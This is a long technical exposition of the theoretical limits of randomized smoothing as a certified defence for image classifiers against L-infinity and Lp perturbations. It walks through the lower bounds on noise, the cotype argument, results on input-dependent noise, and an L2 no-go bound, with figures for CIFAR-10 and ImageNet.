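Let D be the noise distribution and D + v the same distribution shifted by the attack. For D to protect every base classifier, the total variation distance between D and D + v must be at most δ for every allowed v. If the distance exceeds δ for some v, then the probability of some event S falls by more than δ when the attack shifts the noise, and one can build a classifier around S that breaks the guarantee.

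Blum and colleagues use a base classifier that returns class 1 with probability 1 − q/2 on S and (1 − q)/2 elsewhere, where q is the probability of S after the attack. The randomness is needed because a classifier that always returned class 1 on S and class 0 elsewhere might not flip. For example, if the attack lowered the probability of S from 0.99 to 0.55, class 1 would still win. In this example the random classifier returns class 1 with probability 0.725 on S and 0.225 elsewhere. Class 1 gets 0.225 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.72 of the vote before the attack, a gap of 0.44 over class 0, and 0.225 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.5 after it, a tie. In general, the gap before the attack equals the fall in the probability of S, which is more than δ, and the attack always ends in a tie. Their tie-breaking rule gives the tie to class 0, so the prediction changes.

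An attack can change each class's share of the votes by at most the total variation distance, so it can close a gap of at most twice that distance. A distance of at most δ/2 is therefore enough for the guarantee, while a distance above δ rules it out. Between δ/2 and δ, whether the guarantee holds depends on the distribution.

### In one dimension the noise must spread out

Suppose first that the input is a single number, the noise is η, and the attack adds ε. Two arguments show that η must be large.

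One uses Chebyshev's inequality. If η is usually much smaller than ε, the noise sits near 0 before the attack and near ε afterwards, and the two are easy to tell apart. More exactly, η lies within ε/2 of zero with probability at least 1 − 4E[η²]/ε². The shifted noise lies within ε/2 of ε with the same probability, so it lands near zero with probability at most 4E[η²]/ε². The difference between these two probabilities can be at most δ, which gives

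E[η²] ≥ ε²(1 − δ)/8

This bound is weak when δ is small. A tiny δ means the shift must barely change the noise distribution, which should take noise much larger than ε, yet the bound never requires more than 0.35ε.

The other argument handles small δ by showing that no interval of length ε can hold more than δ of the noise's probability. Blum and colleagues prove this by tiling the line with copies of the interval and adding up the differences between neighbours. Using a half-line proves it in one step. The chance that the noised value is at least a + ε is P(η ≥ a + ε) before the attack and P(η ≥ a) after it, and the difference is the probability that η lies between a and a + ε.

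Now cover the interval from −τ to τ with pieces of length ε. It takes at most 2τ/ε + 1 of them, so the noise lies inside with probability at most (2τ/ε + 1)δ. For τ = ε(1 − δ)/(4δ) this is (1 + δ)/2. At least (1 − δ)/2 of the noise is then further than τ from zero, so

E|η| ≥ ε(1 − δ)²/(8δ)

and E[η²] is at least the square of that. For δ above 0.2 the Chebyshev bound, and for δ below 0.2 the covering bound, is enough to give a single formula that Blum and colleagues use from here on:

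E[η²] ≥ ε²(1 − δ)/(200δ²)

### Many directions at once

With d pixels, take an attack v and look only at the noise along it, the number v·η. The attack raises this number by ‖v‖₂². Looking at one number instead of the whole image can't make the shift easier to detect, so the one-dimensional bound applies with ‖v‖₂² in place of ε. Dividing by ‖v‖₂² gives the mean square of the noise in the direction of v:

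E[(v·η)²]/‖v‖₂² ≥ ‖v‖₂²(1 − δ)/(200δ²)

The longer an attack is in L2, the more noise the distribution must have in that direction. A single long attack doesn't require large noise in other directions. A designer could add the same large random number to every pixel, which hides any change in overall brightness but leaves everything else in the image clean. An attacker could then raise half the pixels and lower the other half. To rule out noise that is large in only a few directions, Blum and colleagues need many attacks at right angles to each other, all small in Lp and long in L2.

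Vectors with entries +1 and −1 do this, and one can build them by doubling. Start with the single vector (1). Replace every vector w in the list by two vectors of twice the length, (w, w) and (w, −w). For d = 2 this gives

(1, 1) and (1, −1)

and for d = 4

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

Any two of these vectors are orthogonal. If they come from different vectors w and u, their dot product is w·u ± w·u, which is zero because w·u = 0. If they come from the same w, the dot products of the two halves cancel. When d isn't a power of two, the construction uses the largest power of two b below d and fills the remaining coordinates with zeros. This gives b vectors, which is always more than d/2 (2,048 for CIFAR-10 and 131,072 for ImageNet). Scaled to have Lp norm ε, each vector has L2 norm ε·b^(1/2−1/p).

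Pythagoras' theorem then adds up the directions, since the squared length of η is at least the sum of its squared components along b orthogonal lines. Each contributes at least ε²b^(1−2/p)(1 − δ)/(200δ²) on average. There are b of them, and replacing b by d/2 costs at most a factor of 4:

E‖η‖₂² ≥ ε² d^(2−2/p) (1 − δ) / (800δ²)

Dividing by d shows that, for L-infinity, the mean squared noise on an average pixel must be at least ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²). The Gaussian's mean square also grows in proportion to d, so at a fixed gap no distribution can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

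### Almost every pixel

An average could still hide a distribution that floods a few pixels and spares the rest. Blum and colleagues exclude this by removing the noisiest coordinate and applying the theorem again to the other d − 1. The theorem still holds there, because an attacker is free to leave the removed pixel alone. At least one of the remaining coordinates must be as noisy as their average, so one can remove it too, and so on. The i-th noisiest coordinate has mean square at least

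ε² (d − i + 1)^(1−2/p) (1 − δ) / (800δ²)

Stopping when 1% of the coordinates are left gives a lower bound on the noise in each of the other 99%. For L-infinity attacks, this bound is a hundredth of the lower bound on the average mean-square noise across all coordinates, or a tenth in terms of standard deviation.

The factor of ten isn't just an artefact of the proof. Suppose a designer adds unlimited Gaussian noise to 99% of the values in an ImageNet image. An attack of 8/255 on the remaining 1,505 values has an L2 length of only 1.2, so σ = 1.8 on them is enough for δ = 0.5. That is a tenth of the σ that Gaussian noise needs when it is spread equally over all values. The base classifier, however, can then use only those 1,505 noisy values.

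### The numbers for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the proven lower bound on the noise's standard deviation is 0.61 for an average pixel (strictly, a root mean square) and 0.06 for the 99% statement. Gaussian noise needs σ = 18 to meet the guarantee. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 are 0.087, 0.009 and 2.6.

With its published constant, the theorem doesn't show that the guarantee is impossible on ImageNet. The 2019 ImageNet classifiers were right 57% of the time at σ = 0.5, and the lower bound of 0.61 is only a little higher. Some correlated distribution with noise between 0.61 and 18 might do far better than the Gaussian. Blum and colleagues say they did not try to optimize constants, and they left open whether the bound is tight.

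Two changes to the proof close much of the gap. The first replaces the orthogonal vectors with an average over all 2^d vectors s with entries ±1. The cross terms in the average of (s·η)² cancel, leaving exactly ‖η‖₂², which avoids the loss from rounding d down to b.

The second is a better one-dimensional bound. No window of length ε holds more than δ of the noise. Place such a window at random, with its right end at T, where T lies between 0 and ε/√2 and exceeds t with probability 1 − 2t²/ε². One can check that this window covers any point z with probability at least 1 − 2z²/ε². The noise therefore lands in it with probability at least 1 − 2E[η²]/ε², and since this can't exceed δ,

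E[η²] ≥ ε²(1 − δ)/2

At δ = 0.5 this is the best possible bound in one dimension, because noise that equals ε/2 or −ε/2 with equal probability attains it. With both changes, the floor for L-infinity becomes

E‖η‖₂² ≥ ε²d²(1 − δ)/2

The table gives the resulting noise levels on an average pixel for attacks of 8/255. The second column gives the winning class's share of the vote when there are two classes and the gap between them is δ.

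| Gap δ | p_A | ImageNet, published floor | ImageNet, sharper floor | ImageNet, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, published floor | CIFAR-10, sharper floor | CIFAR-10, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 97 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 18 | 0.087 | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.022 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

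At δ = 0.5, any distribution that protects ImageNet classifiers against perturbations of 8/255 must add noise of at least 6.1 to the average pixel, six times the range from black to white. The lower bound for 99% of pixels rises to 0.61. A Gaussian meets the guarantee once σ reaches 18, which is within a factor of three of the best possible. Some of that factor comes from the step with the coin-tossing classifier, because a Gaussian already keeps the total variation distance down to 0.5 at σ = 9.

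CIFAR-10 is less settled. All three figures are seven times smaller there, and a floor of 0.87 rules out little because the 2019 classifiers were right 47% of the time at σ = 1. Both versions of the bound are also weak for near-unanimous votes, because the floor goes to zero as δ approaches 1. At the highest p_A that 100,000 noisy copies can establish, the sharper floor for ImageNet is about 0.1, compared with 3.2 for the Gaussian. The central limit theorem closes most of that gap for i.i.d. noise, but these two arguments leave it open for correlated noise.

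### The change at p = 2

For p of 2 or less, a fixed amount of Gaussian noise per pixel is enough in every dimension. For p above 2, the mean square of the noise on an average pixel must grow as d^(1−2/p). The standard deviation must then be d^(1/2−1/p) times what L2 requires at the same ε. This factor, which also divides the Gaussian radius, is already 7.3 on ImageNet for p = 3. Blum and colleagues call the change at p = 2 a phase transition, although the exponent rises continuously from zero.

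### Heavy tails

For i.i.d. noise Blum and colleagues derive a further result about the tails, the probability of very large values. It starts from a version of the theorem for the average length of the noise instead of the average squared length:

E‖η‖₂ ≥ ε d^(1−1/p) (1 − δ) / (24δ)

The largest coordinate of a vector is at least its length divided by √d. For L-infinity, the largest of the d noise values must therefore be of order ε√d on average. Most familiar distributions don't produce such extremes. The largest of 3,072 Gaussian values is typically about 3.7σ, and the largest of 150,528 only about 4.6σ. For a maximum that grows as √d, the probability of exceeding s can't fall faster than about 1/s². In general, Blum and colleagues show that there is some s for which

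P(|ζ| > s) ≥ (cε(1 − δ)/(sδ))^(2p/(p−2))

where ζ is the noise on one coordinate and c is a constant. The exponent is 2 for L-infinity and 4 for p = 4. It goes to infinity as p approaches 2, where the restriction disappears.

Their conclusion that the noise must be heavy-tailed is right for a designer who keeps the same one-dimensional distribution while d grows. For a fixed d, the inequality holds at one value of s, which does not force heavy tails. For example, Gaussian noise with σ = 18 is light-tailed and meets the guarantee on ImageNet.

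The designer has to widen i.i.d. noise as the image grows, even if the noise is heavy-tailed. Shepp (1965), in *Distinguishing a Sequence of Random Variables from a Translate of Itself*, compared an infinite sequence of i.i.d. values with a copy whose n-th value is shifted by a_n. If the sum of the a_n² is infinite, one can tell the two sequences apart with certainty. Kagan (2003) stresses in *Statistical Approach to Some Mathematical Problems* that this holds for any distribution of the values. An attack that adds ε to every pixel makes the sum diverge as d grows. So for any fixed i.i.d. noise, the total variation distance between the noise and its shifted copy goes to 1, and the guarantee fails in high enough dimension.

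Shepp's proof uses the counting classifier used against Cauchy noise, but lets the threshold lie anywhere. For any distribution, the threshold can be placed so that a small shift a changes the probability that the noise falls below it by at least a constant times a. The argument therefore also covers noise with no density at its centre, or with no density at all.

### Is large noise evidence of failure?

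Yang and colleagues object that a bound on the size of the noise is only indirect evidence, because it shows that robust smoothing needs a lot of noise but not that so much noise ruins the classifier. They had already made a similar objection to *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which also derives a lower bound on the noise for L-infinity. In their view, that paper also uses a non-standard definition of robustness.

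In the journal version of their paper, Blum and colleagues reply that their result is more precise. It can be read as a limit on the radius, of order σδ/√(1−δ) divided by d^(1/2−1/p), whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues makes only the dependence on d clear. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and a gap of δ = 0.5, the limit on the L-infinity radius is 3.3/255 with the published constant and 0.33/255 with the sharper one. Gaussian noise certifies 0.11/255 for the same σ and δ.

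This reply works if the designer has already chosen σ. It doesn't address how large a σ the designer can tolerate, and the objection is strong on that question.

Noise with infinite variance is a good test because it satisfies every lower bound on the variance. Yang and colleagues include a family with such noise among their candidates for L1, i.i.d. Pareto noise with density proportional to (1 + |z|/λ)^(−(a+1)), whose variance is infinite when a is 2 or less. Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.01 also has infinite variance, so it satisfies the bound in Blum and colleagues' theorem. But half the time it changes a pixel by less than 0.01, so an attack of 8/255 (about 0.03) is still easy to detect.

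So the variance bound doesn't rule out this noise, but the underlying requirement on total variation does. For i.i.d. noise, Shepp's thresholds turn that requirement into a bound on typical noise values. Let q be the largest probability that a pixel's noise falls in any one window of length ε. Shifting every pixel by ε changes the expected number of values below the best threshold by dq, while the standard deviation of that number is at most √d/2. To keep the total variation distance at 0.5 or less, q can be at most about 0.67/√d, which is 0.17% on ImageNet. Any interval that contains half of the noise must then span at least 288 such windows, so it must be at least 9 wide. The noise on a pixel therefore exceeds 4.5 in absolute value at least half the time, whatever its variance.

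The Cauchy noise that meets the guarantee is even wider. Its Fisher information is 1/(2γ²) at scale γ, and the limit formula for smooth i.i.d. noise gives γ = 12.8 for ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5. Half of its values exceed 12.8 in magnitude, compared with 12.2 for the Gaussian with σ = 18. The two add practically the same amount of noise to a typical pixel, so the Cauchy distribution's infinite variance gives no practical advantage.

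That settles how large i.i.d. noise must be, but not the second half of the objection, whether noise that large is harmful. Comparing σ = 18 with a pixel range of 0 to 1 doesn't prove that it is. Suppose two ImageNet images differ by 0.25 on a typical pixel. Their L2 distance is 0.25 × 388 = 97, or 5.4σ, so a classifier that knows both images and only has to tell which one it is seeing through the noise errs less than once in 200 times. The same holds in any dimension, because the distance between the images grows as √d, just like the noise. Real classification is much harder than choosing between two known images, and nobody would expect a network to work at σ = 18.

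Dependent noise gives a more drastic example. Suppose we add no noise to the image with probability 1/4, and Gaussian noise so wide that the image disappears with probability 3/4. The shifted copy of this distribution differs from the original only in the quarter of cases without noise, so the total variation distance is 0.25, and the guarantee holds for δ = 0.5 and any ε. The expected noise is as large as the theorem could require. Suppose also that there are two classes, and that the base classifier is always right on clean images and picks each class equally often on noisy ones. The correct class then gets 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 of the vote, so the smoothed classifier is right on every image. It is therefore not trivial, although Blum and colleagues write in their abstract that the required noise will eventually lead to "trivial smoothed classifiers".

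This noise does make the certificate useless. A vote of 0.625 is a gap of 0.25, and the guarantee starts at a gap of 0.5. For a class to get more than 0.75 of the vote, the base classifier must return it on pure noise more than two thirds of the time. That alone gives the class more than half of the vote on every image, so the smoothed classifier always returns it. The guarantee is valid but only applies to a classifier that ignores its input. A direct limit on useful certificates therefore needs an assumption about accuracy as well as one about robustness. Yang and colleagues assume that some base classifier can still tell distant inputs apart after smoothing.

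## Does the limit still hold when the noise may change with the input?

The limit still holds in the cases that theorists have settled. Yang and colleagues proved that no noise, even noise that varies arbitrarily with the input, can certify an L-infinity radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, provided distant inputs remain distinguishable under the noise. Their proof covers only predictions that win the vote by a very small margin. For confident predictions, Kumar and colleagues' argument for i.i.d. noise gives the same rate if the noise stays centred on the input. Noise whose strength varies between inputs is also limited by dimension, because the strength can change only very slowly in high dimensions.

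### What counts as useful smoothing

The methods discussed so far add noise from the same distribution to every input. Yang and colleagues consider a more general object, a smoothing scheme, which assigns to each input x its own distribution q_x of noisy copies, and these distributions can be unrelated. A scheme may add more noise to some images than to others, blank out parts of an image, or replace the image with a similar one before adding noise. With two classes, a base classifier can be described by the set U of inputs it assigns to the top class, and p_A is q_x(U), the probability that a noisy copy of x falls in U.

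A scheme is (ε, s, ℓ)-useful in a given norm if it meets two conditions:

- Robustness: whenever x and y are at most ε apart and q_x(U) is at least 1/2 + s, q_y(U) is at least 1/2.
- Accuracy: whenever x and y are at least 1 apart, some set U satisfies |q_x(U) − q_y(U)| ≥ ℓ.

Here ε is the certified radius and s is the margin above one half that a certificate requires. A vote of 1/2 + s means a gap of 2s between two classes, so the robustness condition is Blum and colleagues' guarantee in different notation. The accuracy condition is new, and requires a total variation distance of at least ℓ between q_x and q_y, so that a noisy copy still carries some information about which of two distant inputs it came from.

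Very wide noise violates the accuracy condition. Gaussian noise with σ = 18 protects ImageNet classifiers against changes of 8/255 when the gap is at least 0.5. But if two images differ only in one coordinate, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other, their L-infinity distance is 1, while the total variation distance between them after smoothing is only 2Φ(1/36) − 1 = 0.022. As σ grows, ℓ goes to zero, and every base classifier has nearly the same vote on both images.

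### Signed sums and the factor √d

A smoothing scheme maps each input to a probability distribution, and total variation measures the distance between distributions. The scheme is robust if inputs within ε of each other map to distributions at most 2s apart, and accurate if inputs at distance 1 or more map to distributions at least ℓ apart. Yang and colleagues ask whether any scheme can be both when ε is large. The answer depends on cotype, a property of norms.

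Take vectors x₁, …, x_n, give each a random sign, and add them up. The cotype-2 constant C₂ of a norm is the smallest C for which every choice of vectors satisfies

average of ‖±x₁ ± x₂ … ± x_n‖ ≥ (1/C) · (‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²)^(1/2)

In Euclidean space, the squared length of a sum of vectors with random signs equals, on average, the sum of their squared lengths, so C₂ is small. C₂ is also small for the space of distributions. Total variation is half the L1 distance between densities, and C₂ is at most √2 in L1, so the sum of n unit vectors with random signs has average length at least √(n/2).

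For the L-infinity norm, by contrast, C₂ is at least √d. Let x₁, …, x_d be the standard basis vectors, each with a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Every signed sum of them has entries ±1 and therefore L-infinity length 1, while the right-hand side is √d/C, so C must be at least √d. For an Lp norm with p above 2, the signed sums have length d^(1/p), which gives C₂ ≥ d^(1/2−1/p). No norm on d numbers has a constant of larger order than √d, so the L-infinity constant has the largest possible order.

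Suppose for a moment that the scheme were a linear map. By the accuracy condition, changing one coordinate by 1 moves the distribution by at least ℓ. Changing all d coordinates by +1 or −1 at random then moves it by at least ℓ√(d/2) on average. But this change still has L-infinity size 1, so an attacker can make it in about 1/ε steps of size ε, each of which moves the distribution by at most 2s. Hence ℓ√(d/2) ≤ 2s/ε, or

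ε ≤ 2√2 · (s/ℓ) / √d

No real scheme is linear, because total variation never exceeds 1. Most of the proof therefore replaces the scheme with a linear map.

### From a smoothing scheme to a linear map

The tools come from research on sketching, which compresses each data point into a short random summary that can still be used to estimate distances. Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn (2014), in *Sketching and Embedding are Equivalent for Norms*, proved that a norm has efficient sketches only if a linear map can carry it into a space very close to L1 with little distortion. Distortion is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the map stretches lengths. Others had already shown that Lp norms have efficient sketches for p up to 2 but not above 2, the same dividing line as in smoothing.

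The proof of Yang and colleagues has four steps.

1. The scheme is a threshold map. This is a map that keeps near points near and far points far, with no requirement in between. Here near inputs land within 2s and far inputs land at least ℓ apart.
2. The threshold map leads into a Hilbert space, a Euclidean space that may have infinitely many dimensions. One can represent each distribution by the region under the graph of its density. The squared Euclidean distance between the indicator functions of two such regions is the area between the graphs, which is twice the total variation distance. After rescaling, near inputs are at most √(2s) apart and far inputs at least √ℓ.
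3. Andoni and colleagues turn such a map into a linear one. They first build a map whose image distances are under control at every scale, growing no faster than the square root of the input distance. This requires √ℓ to be at least 9√(2s), so s/ℓ can be at most 1/162. Older theorems from functional analysis then yield a linear map into a space with an Lp-like length of exponent 0.99, with distortion of order (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/ε.
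4. Cotype limits the distortion from below. With exponent 0.99, random signed sums of n unit vectors still have average length of at least 0.70√n. A linear map sends the signed sum of the basis vectors to the signed sum of their images, so its distortion is at least 0.70√d for L-infinity, and at least 0.70·C₂ for any norm.

Combining the two limits on the distortion gives Theorem 7.3 of the paper:

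ε ≤ K (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C₂

where K is a constant that does not depend on the norm or the dimension. Corollary 7.4 inserts the value of C₂ for Lp norms. For fixed s and ℓ, the radius ε is at most of order min(1, d^(1/p−1/2)), which is 1/√d for L-infinity.

The argument only works when the attack is measured by a norm, because it relies on a step from sketches to embeddings. Khot and Naor (2018) showed in *The Andoni–Krauthgamer–Razenshteyn characterization of sketchable norms fails for sketchable metrics* that this step does not hold for general distances. The proof therefore does not carry over to attacks measured by, for example, the number of edits to a text.

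### Gaussian noise attains the rate

For p of 2 or more, two inputs at Lp distance 1 are at least 1 apart in L2, so Gaussian noise satisfies the accuracy condition with ℓ = 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1. Its certified radius at p_A = 1/2 + s is σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + s)/d^(1/2−1/p). Fixing ℓ fixes σ, and for small s and ℓ the two formulas combine to

ε ≈ (s/ℓ) / d^(1/2−1/p)

This has the same power of d as the upper limit, so input-dependent noise cannot improve the rate in d. The two differ in their dependence on s/ℓ. At s/ℓ = 1/162, the fourth root of s/ℓ in the upper limit is 0.28 and the Gaussian's factor is 0.006, so even with K = 1 the theorem would still allow a 45-fold improvement.

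Yang and colleagues state that Gaussian noise attains the rate for every p ≥ 1, but under their definition this fails at p = 1. Adding 1/d to every coordinate is a change of L1 size 1 but L2 size only 1/√d. For this change to stay detectable, σ must shrink as 1/√d, and the L1 radius shrinks with it. Uniform noise in a cube does attain a constant L1 radius, because the same change moves a constant share of the cube outside its original position.

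### How much the theorem rules out

Since K is unspecified, the theorem gives no radius for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It describes only how the radius scales.

The theorem also applies only to the closest votes. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, the condition s/ℓ ≤ 1/162 limits s to 0.006, and hence p_A to 0.506. At that p_A, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 certifies an L-infinity radius of 0.02/255 on CIFAR-10. The certificates people care about have p_A of 0.9 or 0.99, and the theorem does not directly limit them.

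Some condition of this kind is needed. Noise that leaves the image clean with probability 0.4 and otherwise hides it completely puts any two different inputs at a total variation distance of 0.4, so it is useful with s = ℓ = 0.4 for every ε. A vote of 0.9 then certifies an unlimited radius, but only when the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image, as with the earlier mixture of clean and hidden images.

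A sensible scheme should be able to certify different classes at two distant inputs using the same base classifier. The vote for the first class must then fall from at least 1/2 + s to at most 1/2 − s, so ℓ is at least 2s and s/ℓ is at most 1/2. The theorem covers ratios only up to 1/162. For ratios between 1/162 and 1/2, which include every confident prediction, it does not rule out that some unusual scheme could do better than 1/√d.

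The accuracy condition is also demanding for L-infinity, although Yang and colleagues call it "a very mild assumption". It requires that a change to any single coordinate remain detectable, and the proof relies on those changes. Recognizing a photograph does not depend on any one coordinate. If a scheme had to distinguish only images that differ by a fixed amount on most coordinates, Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d would meet both conditions with an ε that does not shrink, because the distance between such images also grows as √d. So the theorem rules out L-infinity protection that keeps every pixel legible. Whether a network can still recognize images under noise that grows as √d depends on the data, and the objection that Yang and colleagues raised against Blum and colleagues partly applies to their own result.

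Finally, the definition uses one ε for the whole input space. Designers of input-dependent noise want large radii on easy images and accept small ones elsewhere. Their schemes therefore have a small ε under this definition, however large the radii on easy images are.

### Confident predictions when the noise is centred on the input

Kumar and colleagues ended their paper by calling for input-dependent smoothing, but with a small change, their proof covers much of it. Suppose the noise at every input is symmetric about zero, with any shape and strength, and that at the input x its coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviation σ. As before, the base classifier returns the top class whenever the sum of its input's coordinates is below a threshold. The threshold is s_A above the sum for x, which makes the vote at x equal to p_A.

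The attacker raises every coordinate equally until the sum passes the threshold. At the new input the noise is again symmetric, so the noisy sum lies above the threshold at least half the time. The strength and shape of the noise there make no difference. Chebyshev's inequality limits s_A exactly as it did for i.i.d. noise, and

R_p ≤ σ / (√2 · d^(1/2−1/p) · √(1 − p_A))

This bound is Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues with p_B = 1 − p_A, except that σ is the noise level at x. If the noise at x is i.i.d., the central limit theorem lowers the bound to the Gaussian certificate in high dimension. The result holds for every p_A above one half and at each input separately, so it covers some of the cases that the cotype argument does not. Noise of this kind can raise the L-infinity radius only if it is stronger at x.

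The remaining option is noise with a nonzero mean, which shifts the input in some direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes Anderson and Sojoudi's argument for such noise. They hold that a scheme should account for the data distribution, and show that the noise must then depend on the input and have a nonzero mean. Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies to these schemes, but only when the vote is nearly tied.

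### How fast the noise level may change

Choosing a different σ for each input could help even for L2. An image near a decision boundary needs weak noise, or the network will misclassify it. An image far from any boundary could use strong noise, which would raise the cap of about 3.8σ that sampling puts on its radius. Strong noise also hurts some classes more than others. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.12 to 1 lowers the accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while the accuracy on ships at σ = 1 is 68%. These figures come from *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021), which analyses Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ(x) varies with the input.

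They first show that such noise never yields a larger L2 radius at x than σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p_A), the radius for constant noise at the same level. This is because the half-space classifier's vote falls to one half at the boundary, whatever the noise level there. Any benefit must come from choosing σ(x) well, and the variation itself reduces the radius.

To see the drawback of varying the noise, let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at a nearby point. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.25, the noise vector has length about 13.9. In high dimension this length hardly varies, and here its standard deviation is only 0.18. If the noise at the nearby point is 5% weaker, its typical length is 13.2, nearly four standard deviations less. A base classifier can therefore distinguish the two noise levels by a noisy copy's distance from x, even if the two points almost coincide. When the levels differ, the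 worst-case base classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. It returns the wrong class inside a ball if σ₁ < σ₀ and outside a ball if σ₁ > σ₀.

The length of the noise grows as √d while its spread stays fixed, so the tolerance for a change in σ shrinks as 1/√d. A Chernoff bound on the squared length makes this precise. For σ₁ below σ₀, no certificate at x can cover the nearby point if

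σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d))

The table lists the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that a slightly sharper version of this condition allows. MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the ImageNet row assumes images of 256 × 256 pixels.

| Data set | d | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
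| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The true tolerance is even smaller. Computing the CIFAR-10 thresholds directly from the chi-squared distribution gives 0.984 at p_A = 0.9 and 0.952 at p_A = 0.99993. At these thresholds, the change in noise level uses up the whole margin even for a point at distance zero.

To obtain a certificate, Súkeník and colleagues require σ to change by at most a factor e^(rR) over a distance R, for some small rate r. They then find the largest R at which the worst case still gives the top class more than half the vote. In high dimension a simple approximation describes the outcome. The shift of the input and the change in noise level give the base classifier two nearly independent clues, whose strengths add in squares, and so

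R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2d·r²σ²)

With r = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the certified radius is smaller than with constant noise by 0.4% at σ = 0.12, 2% at 0.25 and 7% at 0.5. At the ImageNet dimension of 150,528, the same r and σ = 0.5 would shrink the radius by about two thirds. Keeping the loss to 2% there would require r to be about 0.0007.

Súkeník and colleagues show that the greater distance between larger images does not help, even though it gives σ more room to change. Distances between images grow as √d, but so does the σ needed for a radius proportional to them. The rate r must then shrink as 1/d, so the relative difference in σ between two typical images shrinks as 1/√d.

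### Earlier certificates and measured gains

Several groups had reported large gains from input-dependent noise. Their methods searched for the σ that gave each test image the largest radius, then applied the formula for constant σ. Súkeník and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show that these certificates are invalid. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 elsewhere. At the point (50, 0), the search keeps increasing σ and certifies class 0 with a radius well above 50. The origin lies within that radius, but there the search starts from σ = 0.25, shrinks it, and returns class 1, which contradicts the certificate.

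One of these groups, Alfarra and colleagues, later repaired its method by storing every certified ball and giving later inputs inside a ball that ball's label. Another method divides the input space into regions with constant σ. With both methods, the smoothed classifier depends on the order in which inputs arrive. Súkeník and colleagues add that the stored-ball rule could give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5 simply because the test images lie far apart.

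Their own method sets σ(x) according to the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that isolated images lie far from the decision boundary. At the small rates the theorem permits, the noise barely varies. At a rate of r = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a base level of 0.12 rises to 0.126 on average.

At base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, the input-dependent method certified more images at large radii than constant noise, but at 0.5 it generally did worse. Ordinary accuracy did not differ significantly. When Súkeník and colleagues raised the constant noise to the average of σ(x), for example to 0.126, the input-dependent method lost its advantage in certified accuracy, so the improvement had come from using about 5% more noise on every image. They could not run the method on ImageNet because the probability calculations became numerically unstable.

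They did find a benefit on synthetic data designed to suit their choice of σ(x), but it disappeared in high dimensions. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 96.0% in 2 dimensions and from 83% to 85% in 60 dimensions, but stayed at 62.3% in 400 dimensions. They had to cut r from 0.2 to 0.005 over this range.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) both cite this limit on input-dependent noise and instead reduce the number of dimensions.

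## Does dimension limit L2 certificates too?

Dimension does not limit L2 certificates if the amount of noise per pixel is fixed. The Gaussian L2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) contains no d, and Kumar and colleagues state that the dependence on dimension they prove for larger p does not apply at p = 2. Yet in *Completing the Picture*, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) report "similar no-go results" for L2, with a factor of 1/√d in their upper bounds on the certified radius. Both results hold because that factor multiplies the length of the whole noise vector, which grows as √d at fixed noise per pixel.

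### A bound from the length of the noise

Let Ψ(R) be the probability that the noise vector has L2 length below R. Then Ψ⁻¹(p) is the radius of the ball around the input that holds a share p of the noisy copies. Wu and colleagues assume only that the smoothing distribution is continuous and symmetric about the origin, which means that a noise vector z is as likely as −z. The certified L2 radius r at an input then satisfies

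r < (5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹(p_A / (1 − 5·10⁻⁷))

At p_A = 0.9, one multiplies the radius of the ball that holds 90% of the noise by 5/√d. The correction in the denominator changes the 90% by less than a millionth.

The bound covers far more than i.i.d. noise. Wu and colleagues list noise with dependent coordinates whose level sets are spheres, cubes or cross-polytopes (L1 balls), including spherical noise with power-law tails. Some of that noise has infinite variance, so Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues places no limit on its certified radius. Wu and colleagues' bound still applies, because it uses the radius of a ball that holds 90% of the noise, which is always finite.

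### Where the 5 comes from

Wu and colleagues treat certification as an optimization over all base classifiers with the given p_A at x, looking for the one whose vote for the top class at x + δ is lowest. As in the proof of Kumar and colleagues, a single classifier whose vote drops too low is enough to prove an upper bound on the certified radius. For the ball bound, they use a classifier that returns the top class on the part of a ball on one side of a hyperplane, and an attack perpendicular to that hyperplane.

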